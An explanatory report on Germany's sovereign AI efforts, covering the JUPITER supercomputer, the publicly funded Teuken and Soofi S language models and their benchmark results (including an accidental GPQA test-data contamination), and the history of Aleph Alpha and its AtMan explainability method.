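# Germany's sovereign AI efforts: OpenGPT-X, Teuken, JUPITER, Aleph Alpha and the federal leaders

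## What is sovereign AI, and what computing power has Germany built for it?

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a country or an organisation can build and keep running without a foreign supplier's consent. Germany's federal government has pursued this by paying for language models, first Teuken and then Soofi S, and by helping to pay for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, a town between Cologne and Aachen. It has also backed Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that agreed in September 2026 to combine with Cohere of Canada.

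Politicians and vendors apply the word "sovereign" to quite different things, and a system can be independent in one respect and wholly dependent in another. Five layers are worth keeping apart:

- Chips: who designs and makes the processors, and who could stop the next delivery.
- Data centre: who operates the machines, in which country and under whose law.
- Model: who holds the file of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a language model learns in training (a "7B" model has seven billion). Some developers keep this file and sell access over the internet. Others release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a fully open one, which also comes with its training code and a detailed account of its data.
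- Data: where the training text came from, and who can see what users type in. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- Ownership: who owns the company or the machine, and could sell it.

A foreign cutoff would take effect at a different speed in each layer. A company that rents a model over the internet loses access as soon as the supplier cuts the connection. A downloaded model keeps working, and an installed chip works until it breaks. A ban on chip exports would therefore do harm slowly, by blocking spare parts and new machines.

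On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers suddenly lost access to them until 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association, which represents the country's AI companies, called the episode a wake-up call.

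The order showed that a government can take a hosted model away from paying customers almost overnight. It is weaker evidence that Germany must train its own models, because customers could have kept using a downloaded open-weight model from any country under the same order. Training models at home requires a very large computer, but it lets Germany know what went into them and make new ones if foreign developers stop publishing theirs.

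Three federal ministries divide the work. The economics ministry funded OpenGPT-X, the research project behind Teuken, and now funds Soofi. The research ministry helps fund JUPITER. The digital ministry, created in 2025, oversees the federal administration's own IT and leads on applying the EU's AI Act in Germany.

### JUPITER

JUPITER stands on the campus of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre. The centre's supercomputing institute, directed by Thomas Lippert and Kristel Michielsen, designed the machine with EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers. Nearly all of the computing power is in one part, the Booster. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) lists 5,884 Booster nodes, each roughly a server. Every node has four Nvidia GH200 "superchips", for a total of 23,536. Each GH200 combines Grace, a general-purpose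 processor with 72 cores, and Hopper, a graphics processor (GPU) that does the heavy arithmetic and has its own 96 gigabytes of very fast memory.

A large model does not fit into 96 gigabytes, and even a small one would take far too long to train on a single chip. The training software therefore splits the work over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results at every step. If the links between them are slow, adding more chips stops speeding up training. Inside a JUPITER node, any two GPUs can send each other 150 gigabytes per second in each direction. Between nodes, each GPU has one connection that uses InfiniBand, Nvidia's network technology for supercomputers. It carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second, a sixth of the speed inside a node.

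The designers divided the nodes into groups of 240, with five racks in each group. Within a group, all nodes can communicate at full speed at once. Sixteen links, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, connect each pair of groups. Programmers try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one node, and use the links between groups for less frequent exchanges.

JUPITER's project budget is 500 million euros. Schöne, in *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*, reported that this includes the data centre and several years of electricity; ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance* gives the period as six years. According to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), EuroHPC JU paid half, and the research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC JU nevertheless owns the whole machine, so the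 most powerful computer in Germany is European property.

JUPITER began trial operation in May 2025. In June, still incomplete, it entered the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in fourth place with 793 petaflops. A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva inaugurated the machine on 5 September 2025. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists it at 1.000 exaflops, or 10^18 operations per second, which made it the fourth "exascale" system on the list and the first outside the United States.

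JUPITER has since dropped one place because a Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the list at number one in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. JUPITER was fifth in the November 2026 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten since June.

It is less clear whether JUPITER has formally left its trial phase. The project partners expected full technical acceptance, when the buyer certifies that the system meets its contract, in February 2026, but public confirmation of this is hard to find. The machine had considerable early trouble, though perhaps no more than is normal for its size. At the inauguration, Lippert put failures at up to five percent and said the manufacturer would replace the parts free of charge.

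A second part of JUPITER, the Cluster, is unfinished. It uses ordinary processors for work that does not suit GPUs, and Europe meant it to show that it could supply its own chip, the Rhea1 from the French company SiPearl. The plan called for more than 1,300 nodes with two Rhea1 processors each. The chip was due in 2021. Rißka's *Deutscher Supercomputer* reported in September 2026 that SiPearl was finally delivering it, but for only 162 nodes. Jülich is equipping another 582 nodes with processors from the American company AMD and expects full integration in 2027.

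The Cluster was originally planned to add about 5 petaflops, half a percent of the Booster's speed, so its delay barely affects JUPITER's usefulness for AI. But the delay does show how far Europe is from independence in chips. Rhea1 uses processor cores designed by Arm in Britain, and TSMC manufactures it in a process that Rißka considers four or five years behind.

### Ranking speed and AI speed

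The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, and it counts only calculations with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Climate and molecular simulations need that precision because they repeat a calculation millions of times, each time using the previous result, and small rounding errors can grow until they make the answer useless.

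Training a language model requires far less numerical precision. Each step adjusts the parameters only slightly, based on a small, noisy sample of text, so a little extra rounding error makes hardly any difference. Developers mostly use 16-bit numbers and increasingly 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory and can be moved faster, and designers can fit many more circuits for them on a chip of the same size.

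Herten and colleagues put JUPITER's speed at 1 exaflop for 64-bit calculations and more than 40 for 8-bit ones. EuroHPC JU advertises "up to 80", but that figure assumes sparse matrices, which are tables of numbers in which the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros. Ordinary training rarely allows this, so 40 exaflops is more realistic at 8 bits, and about 20 at 16 bits.

Fifth place in the TOP500 is a poor guide to where Germany stands in AI. The ranking measures the wrong kind of arithmetic for comparing AI capacity, and many of the largest AI machines are missing from it because, as Schöne noted, Amazon, Google, Meta and Chinese operators do not submit results.

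### How large a model could JUPITER train?

At the inauguration Lippert said that "the most complex AI models" could now be trained in Jülich. A rule of thumb makes it possible to check:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

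For a model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives about 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and take steps to reduce them.

Suppose JUPITER has 24,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. If it achieves 40% of this in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, it delivers 9.6 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take just over a million seconds, or 12 days.

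The round figure of 10^15 operations per second per chip is reasonable for 16-bit training. Forty exaflops spread over 23,536 chips is 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second each at 8 bits, and so about 0.85 × 10^15 at 16 bits. Herten and colleagues write "more than 40", so the true value is somewhat higher. At 0.85 × 10^15, the run would take between 14 and 15 days, while a run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would take about a week. The 40% assumption is less certain, because it is difficult to keep that pace across a whole machine with regular hardware failures.

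| Training run | Compute | Time on all of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 5 hours |
| 110 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 10^25 FLOP | about 12 days |
| A run a hundred times larger | 10^27 FLOP | about 3.3 years |

So Lippert's claim is right for models around the legal threshold and wrong for models a hundred times above it. But a project wouldn't normally get all of JUPITER for 12 days. EuroHPC JU and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, allocate its computing time, and language-model projects compete for it with work in physics, climate research, chemistry and biology. For a publicly funded German model, the size of this allocation therefore matters more than the size of JUPITER itself. A project with a tenth of the chips would need four months to reach 10^25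 FLOP.

### The JUPITER AI Factory

"AI factory" is the EU's name for a supercomputing centre that also gives companies and researchers computing time and help with AI. Europe has 19, and Jülich's is the only one built around an exascale machine. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre coordinates it, and the partners are RWTH Aachen University, the AI centre hessian.AI, and two institutes of the applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, IAIS and FIT. Belgium and Hungary have smaller "antennas" linked to it.

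According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *JUPITER AI Factory Brings Exascale Power to Business and Science*, the JUPITER AI Factory is open to start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, larger industrial companies, research institutions and public bodies. It offers them computing time, training, advice and help with preparing data. The support is free for start-ups and smaller firms.

The JUPITER AI Factory receives about 55 million euros from EuroHPC JU, the federal government and the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse. *Consortium kick-off for the JUPITER AI Factory*, hessian.AI's account of the launch in November 2025, breaks this down into 25 million for the AI Factory itself and 30 million for JARVIS, a new module for running models (inference).

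A supercomputer is badly suited to inference. Its users submit a job, wait in a queue and collect the result, which works for a training run of several weeks but not for a hospital or public office that wants an answer in two seconds. JARVIS is meant to be always on, like a cloud service, and to include experimental European technology. The partners also want it for methods that let a model use more computation on a hard question, for instance by comparing several solutions before answering. Without something like JARVIS, an organisation that trained a model in Jülich might have to rent a commercial cloud to use it.

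There is little evidence so far of AI work done on JUPITER. The early-access programme took in more than 30 projects, and EuroHPC JU lists large-scale AI among their fields. Jülich's engineers also used language-model training as one of the tests for comparing bids for the machine. But NVIDIA's *Now Live*, published for the inauguration, emphasised climate research, neuroscience and quantum simulation. Later news from the AI Factory concerns services more than results. It covers cooperation with NVIDIA's programme for start-ups and, in Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *JAIF News* (2026), a new website and a survey of what start-ups need. None of these announcements presents a finished language model trained on JUPITER.

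Some of those involved think the whole effort is too small. Holger Hoos, who heads the AI centre at RWTH Aachen, said at the launch that the AI Factory was an important milestone "but it is not enough", and that the other European AI factories would not be enough either. He wants the EU to build its planned "gigafactories", which are much larger AI centres, as fast as possible.

### The Industrial AI Cloud, and the American chips

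Germany's other large new AI installation is the Industrial AI Cloud, which Deutsche Telekom runs commercially in a data centre in Munich. The company announced it with Nvidia in November 2025, as an investment of about one billion euros with up to 10,000 Nvidia chips, and opened it in early 2026. JUPITER has more than twice as many chips, but they are from an older generation.

The two differ most in how users get access. Scientists apply for time on JUPITER, and reviewers decide which projects deserve it, while Telekom's customers pay under a contract. A contract suits a car maker that wants to run a model every day on confidential design data, whereas applying for time suits a university group with no computing budget.

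Both depend on Nvidia, and critics have asked what is sovereign about that. Schöne said Europe lacks the expertise to build supercomputers without American help. Telekom points out that a German company operates the plant on German soil and that customers' data stay under German and European law. EuroHPC JU cites the research it funds towards a complete European supply chain, from processors to software.

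These replies are sound but limited. Neither installation needs anyone's permission to keep running, whereas Anthropic's customers did need permission to keep using its services in June 2026. There is also little sign of a hidden off switch. heise online's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* notes that nobody has ever discovered a remote kill switch in processors from companies such as AMD and Intel. That is some reassurance about Nvidia's processors too, though it doesn't prove that they have no such switch.

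The replies do not address longer-term dependence on suppliers. JUPITER has needed replacement parts since its first months, and only Nvidia can supply its chips. Its successors will face the same problem with a different supplier. Europe's second exascale system, Alice Recoque in France, should pass its acceptance tests in the second half of 2027. AMD will provide most of the processors and the AI accelerators, while SiPearl's next processor, Rhea2, will play only a minor role.

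## How were the publicly funded models built, and how good are they?

OpenGPT-X, the first of the economics ministry's two language-model projects, ran from January 2022 to 31 March 2025 with about 14 million euros from the ministry. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* lists ten partners. The Fraunhofer institutes IAIS and IIS led the work, and the others were Forschungszentrum Jülich, TU Dresden, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the cloud company IONOS, Aleph Alpha, the insurance-technology firm ControlExpert, the broadcaster WDR and the German AI Association. Mehdi Ali and Michael Fromm of Fraunhofer IAIS were core members of the team that trained the model, and their colleagues Nicolas Flores-Herr and Joachim Köhler helped manage the project. All four went on to work on its successor, Soofi.

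### Teuken

OpenGPT-X produced Teuken-7B, a model for all 24 official EU languages. The team trained it from scratch instead of adapting another developer's model. They used JUWELS, an older supercomputer in Jülich whose GPU section has 3,744 Nvidia A100 chips. Version 0.4 came out in November 2024 after 4 trillion tokens of training, and version 0.6 followed after 6 trillion.

About half of the training text for version 0.4 was in languages other than English, about 40% was in English, and the rest was computer code. Fraunhofer IAIS puts the non-English share for Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8%. For version 0.6, *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) gives an English share of 41.7%. English, German, French and Spanish together make up around two thirds of the tokens, while Maltese makes up 0.09%.

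One of the team's experiments complicates the case for multilingual data, because switching to better English text late in training helped more than continuing with the multilingual mixture. After 2.85 trillion tokens, the developers trained two copies of the model up to 3 trillion. One copy stayed on the original mixture, and the other switched to FineWeb-EDU, an English-only collection of educational web pages. The second copy scored 3% better on average across the languages and tests.

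### Why German can cost more than English

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. A common way to make the list is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while many German words are split into several.

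A tokenizer made for English might split *Krankenversicherungskarte* (health insurance card) into seven tokens, Kr-anken-vers-icher-ungs-kar-te, while one made with plenty of German might need only three, Kranken-versicherungs-karte. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 7B model would need 98 billion operations to process the seven tokens and 42 billion to process the three. The extra tokens also take up more of the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, and Teuken's holds only 4,096 tokens.

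The OpenGPT-X team therefore trained its own tokenizer on an equal number of documents in each of the 24 languages. To test it, Ali and colleagues measured the average number of tokens per word in 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in every language. In 19 of the 24 languages, their tokenizer used about as many tokens as comparable tokenizers, or fewer. The benefit was largest in languages with long or complex words, such as Finnish, German and Hungarian. This is good evidence that the tokenizer lets the model process text with less computation, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are better.

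### Teuken's results and limits

Ali and colleagues compared Teuken with models of up to 8 billion parameters on four tests in 21 languages: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (common sense), TruthfulQA (resisting popular falsehoods) and MMLU (broad knowledge). The instruct version of Teuken, which the team had trained further to follow requests, came first with an average of 57.0%, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. Its lead came from the 15 less widely spoken languages. In the other six, Llama led with 62.3% and Mistral 7B had 61.3%.

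Teuken's weak point was MMLU. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6* reports that the base model, which has only learned to continue text, scored 45.3% on MMLU, against 55.6% for Llama. The base model came third of seven on the average of all four tests. Fraunhofer IAIS had announced version 0.4 with a chart that ranked Teuken first but left out MMLU.

The choice of competitors also helped. The team excluded models distilled from larger ones, and the comparison included no Qwen model from Alibaba. The translated tests don't exist in Croatian, Irish or Maltese, so some of the languages with the least training text have no scores.

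One version of Teuken 0.4 was available for commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence. A second version, for research only, scored one to two percent better because its instruction training included datasets that ruled out commercial use. The team at first withheld the base model. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*, base models are particularly likely to produce inappropriate or harmful text, but anyone interested in using the model could ask the institute, which would coordinate and support its use. The team later published the version 0.6 base model for non-commercial use.

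In the model card, the developers warn that Teuken "is not free from biases and hallucinations" and that it may produce toxic text even though they filtered the data. They also advise against using it for mathematics or code. These warnings are not very informative, because the card has no measurements of how often these problems occur.

### Soofi S

Soofi, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models, started in November 2025. The economics ministry contributed around 20 million euros, according to Ermisch (2026) in *AI made in Germany*. The German AI Association coordinates the project. Fraunhofer IAIS, Fraunhofer IIS and DFKI take part again, joined by TU Darmstadt, the University of Würzburg, the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, the L3S research centre, and the start-ups ellamind and Merantix Momentum. All three technical leads, Ali, Fromm and Max Lübbering, co-wrote the Teuken paper.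 This time they aimed at two languages instead of 24.

The consortium announced its first model, Soofi S, in June 2026 and published the technical report in July. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains that Soofi S uses the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged.

The design saves computation in two ways. The first is a "mixture of experts". In 23 of the model's 52 layers, the parameters are divided among 128 small networks, called experts. A router picks six of them for each token, and two more experts handle every token. The model therefore uses only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters per token, while a "dense" model would use all of them.

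The second saving is in memory. An ordinary language model stores data about every earlier token and rereads all of it for each new one, so long texts become slow. In Soofi S, only six layers do this, while 23 Mamba-2 layers keep a fixed-size summary. The stored data grow by about 6 kilobytes per token, or 240 megabytes for a text of 40,000 tokens. The dense models in the comparison need 11 to 53 times as much. With 32 requests of that length at once, Soofi S produced 4,820 tokens per second on one Nvidia B200 chip, more than nine times as many as Mistral's Ministral 3 14B.

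Soofi S owes that speed to Nvidia's design, and Nemotron 3 Nano is just as fast. Droste and colleagues sensibly copied the design because standard software already supported it and using it allowed a direct comparison with Nvidia's model. They also used Nvidia's tokenizer, although a European tokenizer had been one of the main results of OpenGPT-X. Nvidia's filtered web collections supplied about half of the text for the first training phase. Much of what went into Soofi S was therefore freely available American work, though this gives Nvidia no power to switch the model off.

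Training had three phases:

- 20 trillion tokens of varied text, 7.2% of it German
- 6.6 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, 15.3% of it German
- 0.1 trillion tokens of long documents, up to a million tokens each

In Nvidia's own recipe, all languages other than English make up about 5% of the training data. Good German text was scarce, so the team repeated the best web pages more than eight times and added machine translations of English text. It also bought a licence for 193 million newspaper and trade-press articles from Genios, a German press archive.

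The run took place on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud between 24 March and 13 May 2026. It used up to 512 B200 chips and about 253,000 GPU-hours. (Ermisch reports up to 1,024 chips, but the consortium's own documents agree on 512.)

By the rule of thumb for training compute, Teuken 0.6 took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Soofi S took 5 × 10^23. The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold is 40 times Teuken 0.6's figure and 20 times Soofi S's. At the speed assumed earlier, the whole of JUPITER could train Soofi S in about 15 hours.

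### How good is Soofi S?

Droste and colleagues first reported averages of 79.1 in German and 70.1 in English. The revised report gives 85.3 and 77.3. The averages rose because the team removed a difficult test, GPQA, and a group of tests that contained it, not because the model had improved. The team had found GPQA questions in the training data.

| Base model | Developer | Active parameters | English | German |
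|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | Soofi consortium | 3.2 billion | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 3.2 billion | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Alibaba | 3 billion | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | 14 billion | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 27 billion | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 71.1 | 79.4 |

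The two averages show that Soofi S beats Olmo and Apertus, the strongest models whose developers also disclose their training data. Qwen3.5, which uses about as many parameters per token, is better in both languages. The consortium's claim that Soofi S outperforms every "European sovereign baseline" depends on leaving out France's Mistral, whose Ministral is slightly ahead in English. Because the two averages come from different sets of tests, they don't show that Soofi S is better in German than in English.

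The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative, because the two models have the same design and differ mainly in their data. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher on the German average and 15.1 points higher on a test of German proficiency, and its English didn't get worse. That is a real improvement for German-speaking users. But besides changing the share of German in the training data, the team altered the mix of web, academic and synthetic text and added reworded practice questions from standard benchmarks in both languages. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of the tests.

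The code results show the same pattern. Soofi S beat Nemotron on HumanEval and MBPP, two old and widely known programming tests. On LBPP, which was designed to limit contamination (test questions in the training data), it scored 31.0 against Nemotron's 38.1.

Soofi S's clearest weakness is competition mathematics in German, where it scored 56.0, behind Nemotron (58.1), Gemma (65.6) and Qwen (76.5). It also trailed Gemma on factual questions, 79.0 to 83.5. Droste and colleagues attribute this to the model's small number of active parameters and expect that connecting it to a search system would help.

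Soofi S can take in a million tokens, but it did poorly on one of the 13 long-text tasks in the RULER benchmark, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). When asked to find the most frequent words in a text of more than 32,000 tokens, it was right about 3% of the time, compared with 60 to 64% for Nemotron. The two models did about equally well on the other twelve tasks. The developers of Soofi S attribute the gap to a lack of artificial extraction exercises in their long training documents.

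A testing mistake shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. Soofi S initially scored 9.8 on one English mathematics test because the software cut off its answers before the model reached a result. With longer answers allowed, it scored 79.4.

### How GPQA questions entered the training data

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. Its questions reached Soofi S through QA-base, a small dataset that the team built to familiarise the model with test formats. QA-base was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Most benchmarks have separate practice and test files, and the team's software picked the files labelled "train".

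GPQA has no practice questions. It was published as a single file containing the real test, and Hugging Face, the platform that hosts it, labels such a file "train" by default. The software therefore selected the test as training data, and the team trained the model on reworded versions of it in English and in machine-translated German.

The developers tracked the scores during training but saw nothing odd. The score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, a smaller gain than the 18.3 points on HumanEval. Soon after the release, people outside the project found the questions by reading the published dataset. Until then, the model's 9.6-point lead over Nemotron on GPQA-Diamond had counted as one of its successes.

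The team confirmed the error and checked the rest of QA-base. It found the same problem with three other benchmarks, none of which it had used in its evaluation. It then removed GPQA from the results of all 16 models and published a corrected dataset. Its software now uses a list of approved files for each benchmark instead of relying on file labels. The team now also searches its training data for word sequences that match test questions.

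That last check is weaker than it sounds. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that such searches miss reworded questions with the same meaning, and the GPQA items in QA-base were reworded. The list of approved files is the better safeguard. The problem also affects models other than Soofi. The same paper found equivalents of 78% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming benchmark, in Olmo 3's training data.

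Flores-Herr sees the episode as proof that openness works, and he has a point, because outsiders could hardly have found the questions if the consortium had published only the model. The Decoder also reports that ellamind confirmed the other results with unpublished test questions, though ellamind is a member of the consortium.

### Was Soofi S "overtrained"?

Critics also objected to the amount of training. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule. Soofi S was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter, or over 8,000 per active parameter.

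Fromm replied that newer research shows the old rule does not apply to mixture-of-experts models, and that repeated documents do less harm in them because different experts can benefit from the same text. He also noted that Nvidia trained its models on up to 25 trillion tokens.

Fromm is right to reject the charge, but a simpler reason is that the Chinchilla rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run a model after training. With the compute used to train Soofi S, the rule gives a dense model of about 65 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. That model would need 20 times as many operations per token as Soofi S. Developers who expect heavy use routinely train smaller models for longer. Teuken 0.6 was trained on about 860 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 1,900.

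The team discarded a final training stage of 0.3 trillion tokens because it brought no clear benefit. This gives the critics some support, but the stage was only about one percent of the run. Their case would be stronger if training on the last trillions of tokens had brought no improvement.

### Release, and the competition

The consortium calls Soofi S open, but its release has been slow. In August, Soofi described the base version in its model card as a closed beta for selected partners and "not an open release", and promised a permissive licence and free access later. According to the card, the base model has had no safety training, and the entry on whether it has met quality standards reads "TODO". Researchers at L3S are working on preventing harmful output, according to L3S's *Soofi Enters Testing Phase with Its Language Model*.

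One instruct version and two reasoning versions, Isar and Rhine, were in beta in July. Reasoning versions work through intermediate steps before they answer. The Decoder expected a release within weeks and reported that a larger model, Soofi L, was already in training. Fraunhofer's *Soofi* gave September as the planned date. On 7 September, however, Ermisch wrote that the consortium was still preparing the general release and would concentrate on larger models if the project continued. The plan for larger models is hard to reconcile with the July report that Soofi L was already in training. No clear public sign of either release has appeared since, so in early December 2026 it is safest to regard Soofi S as a beta and Soofi L as unfinished.

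The newest models in the Soofi comparison date from February 2026, and competitors have released newer ones since. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Competitors are also challenging Soofi's lead in openness. On 3 September, Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token, about seven times as many as Soofi S. The release was supposed to include the training data, and The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported that it did, but KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted a day later that the data were still missing. In October, Soofi gained a German rival when Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, an open-weight model that heise online's *KI aus Deutschland* (2026) describes as meant for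 companies and public bodies with their own infrastructure.

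## What became of Aleph Alpha, and what did Jonas Andrulis say about trust and safety?

Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI research at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 with Samuel Weinbach. For several years German media presented it as Europe's answer to OpenAI. It took part in OpenGPT-X, but unlike the research consortia, it had to make money from its models.

Aleph Alpha released its first commercial models, the Luminous family, in 2022. The largest had about 70 billion parameters, and the family covered English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Customers could use Luminous over the internet or run it on their own machines, which became the company's main selling point.

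Aleph Alpha was short of money from the start. In his written statement for a Bundestag hearing in May 2023, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis put the company's funding so far at 28 million euros, about a thousandth of OpenAI's. Late that year Aleph Alpha announced a round of more than 500 million dollars. The investors included Bosch, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. But the sum also included research, business and licensing commitments, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. A company can spend money from selling shares as it likes, for example on a large training run, while a research or licensing commitment usually pays for something the other side wants.

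In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to PhariaAI, which it called an operating system for generative AI. Customers use it to build and run AI applications and can add models from other developers. Andrulis argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business.

Andrulis was probably right about the business, since it is hard to sell a model when better-funded developers give away good ones. But sixteen months earlier he had told the Bundestag that Europe needed strong commercial companies that could stay at the top through successive model generations, not just a sovereign alternative to GPT-4. After Aleph Alpha changed course, its claim to sovereignty rested mostly on its software and on where customers ran it.

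### How Andrulis lost the company

Aleph Alpha (2025) announced on 24 July that Reto Spörri would join Andrulis as co-chief executive. Spörri had run Lidl's online business and sat on a divisional board at Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT arm. Ilhan Scheer joined from the consultancy Accenture as chief growth officer. The company had over 300 employees and multi-year framework contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and BWI, the IT provider of the German armed forces. Andrulis spoke of "a new chapter" and planned to present the company's strategy on 9 September.

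The company postponed that event and later cancelled it. In October, Aleph Alpha announced that Andrulis would become chairman, while Spörri and Scheer would take over all operations. According to the notice, he would keep supporting the team "with full energy". A few months later he told the Swiss newspaper NZZ, "I'm out." The NZZ reported that he had been pushed out. Andrulis declined to comment on the new management or on the Schwarz Group's influence. He soon announced a new AI start-up with the consultancy Roland Berger.

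It is unclear how much of this the Schwarz Group caused. The Decoder puts the group's stake at around 20 percent before the change of leadership in 2025 and at more than 20 percent in April 2026. A shareholder of that size cannot normally dismiss a chief executive alone. If the group forced Andrulis out, it needed other investors' support or special contractual rights.

Aleph Alpha cut around 50 jobs in early 2026. By October it had about 200 staff in Germany, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the July 2025 headcount, the cuts account for only about half of the decline since then.

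### What Andrulis meant by trust

In his Bundestag statement, Andrulis accepted that deep-learning models, like people, are partly unpredictable in their behaviour. He concluded that the companies using them, especially for high-risk purposes, must be able to take responsibility for the results. To do that, they need to know the developer's methods, trace how a result came about, and control the environment in which the system runs. He wrote that one can hardly expect responsible and safe use if an important function can't be traced or can't run reliably on the user's own infrastructure.

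The second half of this argument is right that running a model on its own servers protects a public office against its supplier. But the model gives the same wrong or harmful answers in Heidelberg as in an American data centre, so the claim about trust depends mainly on traceability.

### AtMan, and how far it explains an answer

Aleph Alpha's best-known contribution to traceability is AtMan, short for "attention manipulation". Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, among them Weinbach, described it in *AtMan* (2023). It builds on a mechanism in nearly all language models called attention, a set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next one. The method has four steps:

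1. Run the model on the whole input and record the probability it gives to the answer in question.
2. Pick one piece of the input, such as a word, a sentence or a patch of an image, and scale down the attention paid to it throughout the model.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability of the same answer.
4. Repeat this for every other piece, and rank the pieces by how much the answer suffered.

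The score for each piece is the change in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

influence of a piece = loss with the piece suppressed − loss with the full input

Suppose an official gives the model a lease and asks when it ends, and the model outputs "2027" with a probability of 0.8. Suppressing the sentence that contains the date lowers the probability to 0.2, so that sentence scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Suppressing a sentence about parking lowers the probability only to 0.79, for a score of about 0.01. The software can then highlight the sentence with the date, and the official can check it in seconds.

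AtMan needs an extra run for every piece of the input, which makes it slow on long documents, but it needs hardly any extra memory. Rival methods work backwards through the model to calculate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, which requires storing many intermediate results. In the developers' own tests on text and images, AtMan beat such methods on several measures.

The score measures how much an answer depended on a passage, which is not enough to show that the answer can be trusted. If the lease contains a wrong date, AtMan highlights it as strongly as a correct one. If the model answers from what it learned in training, the input contains no source to highlight, only the words of the question. AtMan can also miss repeated information. When a document gives the date twice in different words, suppressing one sentence may change little because the model can still use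 the other, so both look unimportant. The developers partly address this by suppressing similar pieces together, but this could still miss a loose paraphrase.

AtMan also doesn't show how the model got from the passage to the answer. The model might find the relevant clause and then misread it. The method helps someone check a summary against a document, but it offers little to a regulator who wants to know whether a model will behave well in untested situations.

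### Should the law bind developers?

In 2023, Andrulis complained mainly about Article 28b of the draft AI Act. It would have required developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The draft also suggested involving independent experts.

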